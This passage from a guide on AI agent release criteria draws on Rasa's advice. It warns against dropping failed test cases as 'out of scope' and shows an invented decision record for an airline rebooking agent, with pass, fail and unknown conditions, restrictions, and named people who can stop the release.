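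The least visible exception is calling a failed case "out of scope". Rasa's *AI agent release criteria*, a guide by a company that makes software for building agents, gives a fictional example in which a travel assistant completes 45 of 50 tasks. Two of the failures are timeouts, two are answers that cite the wrong policy, and one is a case in which the assistant did not establish the customer's identity. If the team removes the identity case, the success rate rises from 90% to about 92% and the most worrying failure disappears from the results. Rasa says the team should exclude the case only if the product also makes that task unavailable to customers.

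The raw count in the record would expose this, because a total that drops from 50 to 49 needs an explanation. So would the entry for the software setting that blocks the excluded task. If there is no such setting, customers can still run into the failure. Rasa also treats moving a threshold after a failure as a new product decision, which the team has to record.

### The rebooking agent's decision record

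Rasa's template for the record includes the versions of the agent and the test set, the criteria agreed beforehand, raw counts, failed examples and exclusions. It also names who can pause the release and what signal would prompt a pause. If evidence is missing, Rasa advises writing "unknown" and assigning the smallest experiment that could settle the question. Kota would also note which later changes require rerunning each test.

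The dates and arrangements in this example of the airline's record are invented, like the test results. The record is dated 1 February 2027, after the agent has run unseen and staff have used it without triggering a stop rule. The owner is the manager in passenger services.

| Condition | Evidence | Result | Restriction | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers notice errors | 36 of 40 noticed a wrong date; the interval starts at 77%, above the floor of 70% | Passed for dates, unknown for airports | Only the airports in the original booking | 29 March |
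| Passengers can stop a purchase | No test yet of the 30-second hold with new participants | Unknown | The agent buys only after the passenger approves | 29 March |
| The agent beats the alternatives | On complicated trips, it resolves 82% at $2.54 a case; the workflow resolves 60% at $3.40 | Passed | Complicated trips only | 17 May |
| Named people answer for it | The owner and deputy have accepted in writing; staff time covers 40 cases a day | Passed for this stage | No move to 400 cases a day without at least 12 staff-hours a day | 17 May |
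| No language group is badly served | Outside English, the agent resolves 55% and the workflow 70% | Failed outside English | Workflow by default, with the choice to switch | 1 September |
| Screen-reader users can use it | No test yet with recruited users | Unknown | No passenger release until they have tested it and the airline has fixed any barriers | 26 February |

If the screen-reader test succeeds, the agent starts on 1 March with 40 randomly chosen cases a day from passengers who write in English. At that rate it reaches 3,000 cases on 14 May, and the approvers meet on 17 May to decide whether to widen the release. The owner, the deputy or the on-call engineer can stop the release before then. The flight search enforces the restriction on airports, so the workflow handles passengers who ask to leave from a different airport.
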